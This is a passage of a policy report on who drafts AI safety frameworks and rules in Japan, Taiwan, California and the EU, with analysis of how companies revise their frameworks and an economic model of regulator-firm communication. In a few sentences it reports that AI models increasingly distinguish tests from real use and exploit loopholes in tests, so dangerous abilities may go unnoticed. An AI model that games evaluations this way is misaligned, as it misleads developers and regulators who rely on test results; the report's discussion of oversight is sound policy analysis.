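Each ministry has its own committee for this work. METI's is the AI Guidelines for Business committee. IPA, the public information technology agency that houses Japan's AI safety institute, lists its members in *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (2026). The communications ministry uses a council on AI and society with a panel on AI governance, and published the member lists of both (2025). An earlier METI working group, listed in a ministry roster from 2023, worked on the first version.

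| Body | People listed | From companies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI working group, 2023 | 11 | 3 | ABEJA, Deloitte, PwC |
| METI committee, March 2026 | 16 | 6 | Preferred Networks, Fujitsu, IBM Japan, Weights & Biases Japan, SoW Insight, Digital Matsumoto Lab |
| Communications ministry's governance panel, November 2025 | 32 | 11 | Fujitsu, NEC, NTT Data, KDDI, SoftBank, Rakuten, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Meta, IBM |
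| Cabinet Office panel, attendance on 5 December 2025 | 11 | 5 | Sakana AI, ABEJA, Sony, NEC, Hakuhodo DY |

These counts leave out law firms and industry associations. Companies hold a minority of the places on every list, and no company has more than one person on any of them. On the communications ministry's panel, five of the eleven company members work for American firms, and the August 2026 list still includes the same eleven companies. Google and NTT Data compete for some of the same customers, so neither could easily turn its own framework into a rule for both without the other objecting. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on any of the lists.

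Lawyers have been more prominent than engineers. Seven of the eleven members of the 2023 working group came from law firms, and ABEJA's representative was also a lawyer. One of the seven, Shinnosuke Fukuoka of Nishimura & Asahi, later sat on METI's committee and the Cabinet Office panel. METI's committee also includes two consumer representatives, academics and an official from a public research institute.

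A committee usually comments on a text that its secretariat has prepared, so the secretariat may matter more than the members. METI shared the secretariat work with Boston Consulting Group in 2023, and with the AI safety institute and PwC Consulting by 2026. Consultancies can be a channel for private influence, though a less obvious one than AI developers, because they sell advice on AI governance and can gain from guidance that companies need help to follow. The rosters do not show which sentences any of these organisations wrote. Seats on a committee also do not amount to regulatory capture, which investigators found at Japan's nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident.

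### What the guidelines take from the Hiroshima Process

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, during Japan's presidency. That October they agreed on eleven principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. In December they extended the principles to everyone involved with AI and added a twelfth, on responsible use. The Guidelines for Business reproduce all twelve principles and much of the code.

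The code calls on developers to test their systems before release and at several other points in the life cycle. The risks to consider include:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems;
- control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
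- discrimination, breaches of privacy and disinformation;
- chain reactions that could damage a whole city or sector.

Developers should also write, carry out and publish policies for managing risk, which is the closest the Japanese guidance comes to requiring a safety framework. The policies need not include capability thresholds or conditions under which a developer would stop, so a company could follow the guidance with a much thinner document than METR's example.

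Several items on the list closely match promises that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made to the White House in July 2023. Both cover lower barriers to making weapons, hacking abilities that might have defensive uses, and models that copy themselves. They also share distinctive wording, which makes a common origin much more likely than a general phrase such as "identify and assess risks" would. If so, Japan did adopt company commitments, but foreign companies had made them jointly and governments had reworked them before they reached a Japanese ministry.

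Version 1.2 appears to set weaker expectations for developers than its predecessor did. The ministries' marked-up copy shows the old and new wording side by side. The earlier version told developers of advanced systems that they should comply with the international code, while the new one says that it is "desirable to refer to" it (参照することが望ましい). The instruction on the twelve principles changed in a similar way, from complying with them to acting in line with them. The ministries also seem to have replaced short summaries of the code with its full provisions.

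The marked-up copy does not show who asked for the softer wording. Companies had an obvious interest in it, but so did the government, which had just passed a law to promote AI. The change also fits a code the G7 had always described as voluntary.

There is much less evidence that Japanese firms supplied text. The main body of the guidelines cites no company's safety framework. Its three basic values (human dignity, diversity and sustainability) come from principles the Japanese government set out in 2019, and several definitions appear beside those of an international technical standard. An annex gives practical examples for companies, but the ministries describe these as hypothetical cases and say the annex is based on an earlier METI guideline. Companies may well have influenced what seemed practical or reasonable in committee discussions, but that would be consultation, or perhaps co-drafting,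 rather than regulators using a company's framework as a template.

In one respect, companies follow a template that comes from governments. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report how they follow the Hiroshima code by answering a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, including nine Japanese companies. Companies are easier to compare when they answer the same questions than when each designs its own framework, because they cannot drop a question they dislike. However, they can still answer vaguely, and they check their own compliance.

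### The safety institute's guides

Japan opened its AI safety institute (AISI) in February 2024. That September the institute published a guide to evaluating the safety of AI systems and another on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It revised both in March 2025. According to AISI's *AIセーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026), the evaluation guide draws on the AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.2 of those guidelines refers companies to the institute's guides.

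The same people and offices appear repeatedly in this process. The institute helps run METI's committee and observes the communications ministry's panel, and its director sits on the Cabinet Office panel. This overlap should keep the texts consistent, but an error or omission in one can also easily pass into the others, since few of the people checking a document will be new to it.

Citations alone cannot establish who wrote the guides. A company could lend staff to the institute or send engineers to a working group even if the finished text never mentions the company's own framework.

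Other public laboratories produce technical guidance. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology issued a guideline on the quality of machine learning in 2020 and one on generative AI in May 2025. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology is developing a platform to test the reliability and safety of language models. Three of the four entries in the AISI factsheet's section on private guidelines come from associations in finance and healthcare, and the fourth is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. None of the four is a safety framework from a model developer.

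The institute could become a more independent source of knowledge. On 19 December 2025, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an urgent proposal (*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*). It said that developers worldwide should commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. The institute would at first rely on other public agencies and private organisations, then build its own capacity, with its British counterpart as the benchmark. According to Haggard and McKinney, it was evaluating frontier models by August 2026.

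Testing of this kind would give officials information they could not get from a company's framework. But developers can choose not to commission a test, or can limit what the testers see. The Act gives the institute no power to require tests or fuller access, so Japan's knowledge of the riskiest models depends on good relations with the firms that make them, most of which are foreign.

### Taiwan's public alternative

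Taiwan promulgated its Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in January 2026. A commentary in Taiwan News describes it as a law of guiding principles with few hard obligations. The National Science and Technology Council, which funds research, is in charge of the Act, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs is responsible for developing a system for classifying AI risks.

That classification will determine much of the law's practical effect. Disruptive Competition Project's *Balancing Risk and Innovation*, written when the law was still a bill, describes a draft that dealt with high-risk AI through standards, testing, verification and guidelines on liability. Officials were to develop the risk classes in line with international approaches, including the EU's AI Act, but could adopt their own definition of high risk. The drafters therefore looked abroad for a model, as Japan's did. Because Taiwan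 is not a member of the G7, it had no part in writing the Hiroshima texts and has no formal say in changing them, though it can copy them.

Two public projects give Taiwan's government some technical knowledge of its own. The National Science and Technology Council backed TAIDE, a language model for traditional Chinese. Researchers made it by further training openly available models from Meta. The Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a centre in December 2023 to evaluate AI products and language models. This division of labour resembles the one between the Industrial Technology Research Institute and Taiwan's electronics firms.

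Private companies in Taiwan also build language models, including the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and the chip designer MediaTek. But no Taiwanese or Japanese company is in METR's count of published safety frameworks or among the signatories of the Seoul commitments. A firm may have an unpublished internal policy, but a ministry could hardly adopt one as a public template without revealing it. Taiwan's chip industry has helped write a security standard, but it covers factory equipment rather than AI models.

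If Taiwan writes its own template for advanced AI, a public laboratory is therefore a more plausible source than a private firm. TAIDE would be useful but incomplete preparation. Researchers who adapt an existing model learn about data, fine-tuning and testing, but much less about the decisions a developer faces when training a far more capable model from scratch. A template from the TAIDE team might suit the many Taiwanese companies that build on other firms' models, but offer little guidance on frontier models.

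Public bodies that draft guidance also have interests. The council that promotes TAIDE is also responsible for the law under which TAIDE operates, a dual role like MSIT's in Korea. Officials who write a standard around their own laboratory's methods may find it hard to admit later that those methods are too weak. But the laboratory has less reason than a company drafting a template to burden competitors or keep its evidence secret.

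### Korea, Japan and Taiwan compared

| | Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the pen | MSIT, after consultation | Ministries and the safety institute, with consultancies and mixed committees | Government bodies, with public laboratories as likely technical advisers |
| Whether the text binds | The Act does; fines suspended until at least January 2027 | No; both sets of guidelines are voluntary | The Act is law but contains few firm obligations |
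| Whether one firm dominates | Several large developers, of which only Naver has a published framework in METR's count | No; many Japanese and American firms share the seats | No private model developer comparable to Naver |
| Template written by a national firm | None found | None found | None found |

The three countries lack a firm-written template for different reasons. In Korea, Naver's framework was a candidate, but MSIT seems to have used other sources. Japan's ministries had an international text that their government had helped negotiate, and so many participants were involved in drafting that no company could easily have made its own document the standard. Taiwan had no obvious private document to adopt.

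Because Japan's guidelines impose no penalties, a company gains less by writing its preferences into them than it would in Korea, and it has less reason to fight a rival's wording. If Japan made the guidelines compulsory after one of its constant reviews, seats on the existing committees would become much more valuable. Officials would also have to find another source for thresholds and definitions precise enough to enforce, because the Hiroshima code does not supply them.

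Japan has brought its large technology companies together behind a state-backed sovereign AI company, according to Taiwan News. If that company becomes the country's main developer of advanced models, firms that now sit on the committees as competitors will share an interest in how strictly the state treats it, and the ministries will have fewer independent engineers in Japan to ask for a second opinion.

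## How far a framework binds the firm that wrote it

When Japan's ministries replaced "comply" with "desirable to refer to" in their guidelines, they gave developers more freedom to ignore the international code without removing a single topic. A list of topics is therefore a poor guide to what a regulatory template would do. It matters more who holds four powers:

1. deciding whether a model has reached a threshold;
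2. waiving the safeguards that the threshold triggers;
3. amending the text;
4. deciding what outsiders see.

OpenAI says in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that it does not deploy models that reach its "High" threshold until their risks are "sufficiently minimized" (quoted by METR). *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides what is sufficient. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision, but nobody outside the company can.

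OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework and an earlier version of Anthropic's also let the company take competitors' conduct into account. Such a clause protects a company from losing customers to a less careful rival, but if a regulator copied it into a national rule, a careless release abroad could lower the country's own safety standard.

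A ministry that used a company's framework as a template would have to decide who judges compliance in place of the chief executive. If it copied the text word for word, each chief executive would judge their own company's compliance.

### Turning "where appropriate" into a testable duty

Many frameworks promise a safeguard only where the company sees fit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, says it will seek outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". A typical clause of this kind might read:

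> Where appropriate, the developer will seek advice from outside experts before releasing a highly capable model.

A company that consulted nobody could reply that advice had not been appropriate, and an inspector would have nothing to check. A testable version could build on the cyberattack tier in METR's sample framework (a 50 percent success rate on eight-hour challenges):

> If a model solves at least 40 percent of the eight-hour challenges, the developer must give an evaluator from the ministry's list the same access as its own testers, at least 30 days before release. The evaluator must send its full report to the ministry and the developer on the same day. The developer may not release the model until ten working days later. Only the ministry may grant an exception. It must do so in writing, for no more than 90 days, and publish its reasons.

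The figures are only illustrations, but an inspector could check every part of this duty against a test score, a list of evaluators, access records and two dates. The trigger is 40 percent rather than 50 because the developer runs the first test and might otherwise report a score just under 50. Sending the report to both parties at once prevents the developer from editing it before the other party sees it. The power to waive the safeguard moves from the company to the ministry.

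The stricter wording has drawbacks. If the list of evaluators is short, harmless models will have to wait. Unless the rule specifies the challenges, a developer could choose easier ones. The score may also mislead. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The ministry would also need staff who could understand the evaluator's report and revise the 40 percent figure when it proved wrong.

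### What studies of existing frameworks found

Coggins and colleagues studied version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. They classified its clauses by how strongly each one pushes a decision-maker towards or away from an action. The strongest clauses demand or refuse an action and leave no way to get around them. Weaker clauses request, encourage, discourage or allow it. They applied the scale to the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

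Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found no evaluation that the framework requires. It requests evaluation of some risks in three categories and research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18.

That last result depends partly on their method. They argue that the framework guarantees nothing because it is only a PDF file, but that argument would apply to any voluntary document, however strict. A strict clause could count as a demand now that California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI also tests for bias, false answers and other problems outside this framework, so the narrow coverage is less serious than it looks.

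Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. They base this on OpenAI's decision to remove that level from the text on the grounds that it had played no practical role. The removal shows that OpenAI permits such releases, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI encourages them. Their finding about the chief executive is stronger, because a law that requires a company to follow its framework also protects any discretion the framework allows.

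SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and govern the process. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and others checked them for consistency. Definite commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

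Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, as the other industries have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present but did not assess its quality. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The detailed scores are more relevant to the four powers. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. All twelve scored below 25 percent for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept, and zero for committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. The frameworks therefore usually explain who makes the decision but give outsiders few ways to challenge it.

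A framework combining the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. This suggests a ministry would do better to borrow clauses from several companies than to adopt its national leader's framework. Naver, for example, scored 10 percent overall and zero for security measures to protect its models, but 90 percent for its evaluation timetable, which it has since dropped.

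METR's comparison is more favourable because it counts how many frameworks cover each topic. Between its March and December 2025 editions, the number of frameworks with conditions for halting a release rose by one, as did the number with conditions for halting development. The number with accountability measures rose by two. The March edition also mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung, which METR did not count.

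xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote the framework that METR newly counted as having conditions for halting a release. The February 2025 draft mostly described what the company "would" do, but the final version in August used "may" throughout. For example, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. METR counted more topics in the framework after xAI had weakened several of its promises.

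All three studies are now partly out of date. METR's latest edition, from December 2025, and the SaferAI study both cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of the twelve companies' frameworks up to July 2026. By then, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had issued new versions since SaferAI's assessment. OpenAI's version 2 was still current, although the company had added a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

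### How the companies' format became law

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a format invented by AI companies and their advisers becoming law. In a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and compliance cases, the state legislature said that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". It added that not all developers reported enough to protect the public, so reporting should become mandatory and standardised.

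The law set the topics that every framework must cover but left the content to each developer, which need only describe how it "approaches" each topic. A company could meet the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it consults experts when its chief executive thinks it would be useful. The law would then require the company to follow that policy.

California therefore leaves the first three powers largely with the developer. The developer decides whether a model has reached its thresholds. The law does not provide for waivers, but a developer can write them into its framework. It can also amend the framework, as long as it publicly justifies any material change.

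The California law does more to limit the fourth power. A large developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. If the company redacts a published document, it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

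Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). SaferAI's researchers note it is unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A missed test is easy to identify if the company promised one every three months, but if it promised to test "regularly", the attorney general would first have to persuade a court of what that meant.

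California's design has spread to New York. Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the text of New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical to SB 53's and says both laws leave developers significant discretion. Once the New York act takes effect, a company will be able to use much the same framework in both states.

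Illinois went further in July 2026, when it enacted SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's legislators had removed this safeguard from their own bill. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors examine. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. An auditor with a similar remit could check that the chief executive had signed a decision, but not whether the decision was sound.

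The European Union started from a common text, its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the code with what *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* calls extensive input from companies. Companies that sign it still write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds, but these must be measurable. Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why they changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

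A company could describe a vague threshold and still have covered the topic under California's law, while officials applying the European code could object that the threshold was not measurable. The code's drafters could also reject a company's wording without writing their own rules from scratch. But signing the code is voluntary, and signatories have to send updates only to the AI Office, whereas California's law is compulsory for the companies it covers and makes their frameworks public.

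### Do legal duties make promises firmer or vaguer?

The best argument for laws like California's SB 53 is that companies have broken or withdrawn voluntary promises with few consequences. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in that draft, and the final version a month later had none. SB 53 would require a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release and to justify removing the thresholds.

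The argument against these laws is that they penalise precise commitments. A developer that goes more than three months without a test has broken the law if it promised one every three months, but probably not if it promised tests "as appropriate". A careful company lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. The fines are too small to explain much of this caution, but an investigation could bring bad publicity and expose internal records.

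A legal minimum can weaken a voluntary promise. In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Microsoft committed to discussing possible improvements every six months. A year later it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum under both SB 53 and the European code. In its list of changes, Microsoft described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". In Korea, Naver similarly shifted its framework towards the AI Basic Act and dropped commitments that went beyond it.

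In the broadest study of how companies revise their frameworks, Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. He counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

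Zhu compared framework versions dated before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, to see whether the law made a difference. The share of changes that weakened a framework was 78 percent before and 72 percent after. Companies were clearly loosening their frameworks before the law applied, so it cannot be the main cause, and there is little sign that it stopped them. The comparison cannot measure the law's effect precisely, because it covers few companies and includes Naver, which is not known to have trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply.

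The table shows the six 2026 revisions that Zhu traced. The last column gives the share of material changes, including additions, that a reader could not fully identify from the company's account of the revision.

| Company and date | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, February | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
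| Meta, April | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |
| Naver, July | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than they weakened, and Meta added 57 new ones. These counts weight every change equally, but Meta's change to its rule for high-risk models, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", may matter more than many of its additions.

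Anthropic made the most changes that weakened its framework. Under version 2.2, it would have paused training if a model became too capable for the company's existing security. Under version 3.0, it promises a delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic explained this change publicly and at length, and did not cite the law. It said that it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and that the whole industry had to address some risks together.

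Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help classify the changes, then reviewed the disputed cases himself. Classifications by other Claude models largely agreed on whether a change was material and on its direction, but agreed less on whether the company had announced it. No second person independently checked the classifications, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall direction.

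Companies can also separate their legal duties from their wider promises. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and part of it closely follows the law's wording. SaferAI's researchers judged Anthropic's older voluntary framework to be more comprehensive. If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 requires, the attorney general could find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary one. The ban on misleading statements might still cover those promises, but the state would have to overcome the good-faith exception.

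The compliance document is stricter than the law in one respect, because Anthropic promises a list of changes as well as a justification. But by the time Zhu collected the documents, the company had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers could not check the list against them.

When companies explain revisions to their frameworks, they can leave out much of what changed. Across the eight revisions that companies explained, readers could not fully identify 64 percent of the material changes from the explanations. For 30 percent, the explanation gave no specific indication that anything had changed. Companies failed to fully identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while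 announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would be a simple way to show the changes. When Anthropic published one with version 3.1, it showed all five material changes, two of which the company's written summaries did not fully identify. Even a ministry with no engineers could require such a copy and see which promises a company had changed, but it would need other evidence to learn whether the company had kept them.

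## What regulators learn from firms, and when to let firms draft

A ministry can see which promises a company has loosened from a marked-up copy of the revised framework, but to judge whether those promises were strict enough in the first place, it needs facts that only the company has. Economic theory suggests that asking the company for those facts and then writing the rule can work worse than letting the company write it. The better choice depends on how far the company's interests differ from the public's and how much the ministry can find out for itself.

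### What the developer knows

A developer's information advantage covers at least four things: training compute, unpublished test results, incidents and the cost of safeguards.

The developer can record which chips it used for training and for how long, and so work out the total computation. Outsiders have to estimate that total from details such as the size of the model and its training data, which companies often keep secret too. In Korea, the total helps decide whether Article 32 applies.

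Companies also have test results they never publish. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders could see the added safeguards, but not necessarily how close each test result was or which tests a company had decided not to run.

Incidents often appear first in the developer's own logs. Korea's draft notice covers only incidents that cause harm or serious danger, so a company could choose not to report a near miss that its staff caught in time.

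The drawbacks of safeguards are the hardest thing for a regulator to check. A filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions also blocks some questions from chemistry students, and the developer is best placed to know how often this happens, how much the filter slows the service and what a month's delay would cost. A ministry can ask for a log or repeat a test, but it cannot easily disprove a claim that a stricter safeguard would be too expensive, because that depends on what the company's engineers could achieve if they had to.

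### Why a firm's advice stays vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed party will tell a decision-maker who wants something different. The simplest version of their theory, which Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, also analyse, makes four assumptions when applied to a firm and a regulator:

- The right strictness for a rule is a number between 0 and 1. The firm knows the number, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely.
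- The regulator wants the rule to match that number, and the firm wants a rule that is laxer by a fixed amount, b.
- Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.
- The firm can say anything, cannot prove it and pays no penalty for lying.

Suppose a ministry is deciding how many days before release a developer must give outside evaluators access to a new AI system. The right period is somewhere between 30 days (strictness 0) and 130 days (strictness 1). The developer wants a period ten days shorter than the right one, so b = 0.1.

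The ministry cannot trust an exact figure from a developer. If it did, a developer that knew the right period was 80 days would say 70. The ministry could learn to add ten days, but then the developer would say 60.

The ministry can trust a rough answer from the developer. Suppose the ministry sets 65 days if the developer says the right period is below 100 days, and 115 days if the developer says it is above 100. The developer wants 10 days less than the right period. If the right period is 105 days, the developer wants 95, which is closer to 115 than to 65, so it tells the truth. If the right period is 95 days, the developer wants 85, which is closer to 65, so it again tells the truth. If the right period is exactly 100 days, the developer wants 90, which is 25 days from both 65 and 115, so it gains nothing by lying.

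The lower grade covers 70 days and the upper grade covers 30. In general, each grade must be 4b narrower than the next laxer one, because the developer will be tempted to claim the laxer grade unless it is so broad that its midpoint is too lax even for the developer.

This limits the number of grades, N. If the narrowest has width d, the widths must add up to 1:

Nd + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

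Because d must be greater than zero, N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. At b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two grades and 1.2 for three, so the developer can convey at most two grades, however long its submission. It may convey nothing useful, because there is always an equilibrium in which the ministry ignores the developer and the developer has no reason to be informative.

Within a grade, the ministry does best by choosing the midpoint, which gives an average squared error of one-twelfth of the squared width. Averaging over the best set of N grades gives the regulator's expected loss:

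1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

At b = 0.1, this loss is about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, if the ministry decides with no information. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 18 days with the developer's advice and 29 days without it.

### When the firm should draft

The regulator could instead let the firm write the rule. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares the two approaches. A firm that drafts freely will write the rule it wants, which is always too lax by b, so the regulator's loss is b². At b = 0.1, that is 0.010, about a third of the loss from talk. In the example, the ministry would get a rule that is always ten days too short, which is better than one that is typically wrong by 18 days in either direction.

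| Firm's bias (b) | Grades that talk can convey | Loss if the regulator listens and decides | Loss if the firm drafts | Loss if the regulator decides uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

In this version of the theory, drafting by the firm works better than talk whenever talk conveys any information. With two or more grades, the second term in the formula for talk, b²(N² − 1)/3, is at least b².

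At b = 0.3, the firm can no longer convey any information to the ministry, and letting it draft would produce a loss of 0.090, slightly more than if the ministry decided uninformed. The two losses are equal at b = 1/√12, or about 0.289, which is also the typical error of a ministry with no information. A firm should therefore draft freely only if its bias is smaller than the error the ministry would make on its own.

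This works only if the ministry commits to accepting the draft. A ministry that knew b could read a draft of 70 days, work out that the right period was 80 and write 80 into the rule. A firm that expected this would draft 60, and its draft would be no more reliable than any other advice. MSIT can revise its guidelines at any time, so a firm that drafted one would only be giving advice unless the ministry promised not to change the text.

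Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the two sides' interests are extremely far apart. A firm facing a veto has reason to write a draft the regulator will accept, even if another draft would make better use of what the firm knows.

The ministry does better by announcing a minimum in advance. If it sets a minimum strictness of b and lets the firm choose anything above it, the expected loss under the same assumptions is b² − 4b³/3 for any b up to 0.5. At b = 0.3, the loss is 0.054, well below both 0.083 and 0.090. In the example, the ministry would require at least 60 days and let the developer add more. Blume and colleagues cite a related result that a decision-maker who can commit to following an arbitrator's decisions, based on the informed party's report, does better than one who only listens to the report.

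### How the regulator's own tests change the answer

Suppose the ministry can run tests that narrow the right strictness to a range of width w. Its typical error without further help falls to w/√12, but the firm's bias, b, stays the same. Letting the firm draft freely is now worthwhile only if b < w/√12.

At b = 0.2, a ministry with no tests (w = 1) should let the firm draft, because 0.2 is less than 0.289. If tests show that the right period is between 55 and 105 days, w falls to 0.5 and the limit to 0.144. The ministry should then set the rule itself, at 80 days, because its expected loss would be 0.021, compared with 0.040 if the firm drafted. If the ministry set a minimum, letting the firm draft would still be very slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.019, but the minimum would be the rule in four cases out of five.

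The ministry does not need to know as much as the firm. At b = 0.2, drafting the framework itself works as well as letting the firm draft it when w = 0.69, so the ministry only has to rule out a little under a third of the possible range. But each new generation of AI systems can widen the range again, and a ministry that stops testing will lose this advantage.

Both b and w also vary between clauses of the same framework. A developer and a ministry want much the same thing from a procedure for recording test results, and the developer knows its systems better, so the developer's wording is a sensible starting point. They disagree far more about when to halt a release and who may waive a safeguard. Even a poorly informed ministry may be better off writing those clauses itself, or at least setting a minimum.

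### Where practice differs from the theory

A ministry rarely knows a firm's bias. Suppose a firm is equally likely to want exactly the right rule or one that is laxer by 0.4. Its average bias is 0.2, but the expected loss from letting it draft is 0.080. That is barely lower than the loss from deciding without the firm's information, and twice the loss if the firm's bias were certain to be 0.2. A firm's public support for regulation is weak evidence of a small bias, because a firm with a large bias could also benefit from expressing support.

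The firm may not know the right answer either. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, which can mislead the developer as well as the regulator. If the firm's estimate is typically wrong by s, the loss from its draft rises to b² + s². For a fairly honest firm (b = 0.1) with poor tests (s = 0.2), the loss would be 0.050, five times the figure in the table.

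Squared losses also penalize a rule ten days too short no more than one ten days too long, which is hard to defend for catastrophic risks. Suppose that lax errors do four times as much harm. An uninformed ministry would then choose a strictness of 2/3 instead of 1/2, with an expected loss of about 0.148. The firm's draft always errs on the lax side, so its loss would be 4b². The highest bias at which the firm should draft falls from 0.289 to 0.192, so a firm with b = 0.2 should no longer draft the rule, even if the ministry has no tests.

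The theory also covers only a single decision. In practice a ministry writes many rules, and a firm that wants a say in the next one has some reason to be honest about the current one. Blume and colleagues describe research by Krishna and Morgan in which repeated contact can also leave both sides better off, through a preliminary meeting followed by a second message from the informed party. But a rule that officials adopt once and then neglect can do lasting damage, as with the tsunami standard at Fukushima, which electricity companies had helped to write.

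Blume and colleagues also cite work by Kartik and others in which the informed party faces consequences for misreporting. Under some conditions, including that the true value has no upper limit, that party then reveals everything. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk creates such consequences. With Korea's fines and investigations suspended, a company that makes a misleading submission to MSIT currently risks little beyond its reputation.

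A ministry may also deal with a firm through an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* adds a senior official between a minister and a junior who knows the facts, with the senior's bias opposite to the junior's. For some levels of disagreement, the minister does better by listening to the senior than by delegating, which reverses Dessein's conclusion. A safety institute that leans towards caution could play a similar role between a developer and a ministry, provided its interests were not too close to the developer's.

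### Information capture

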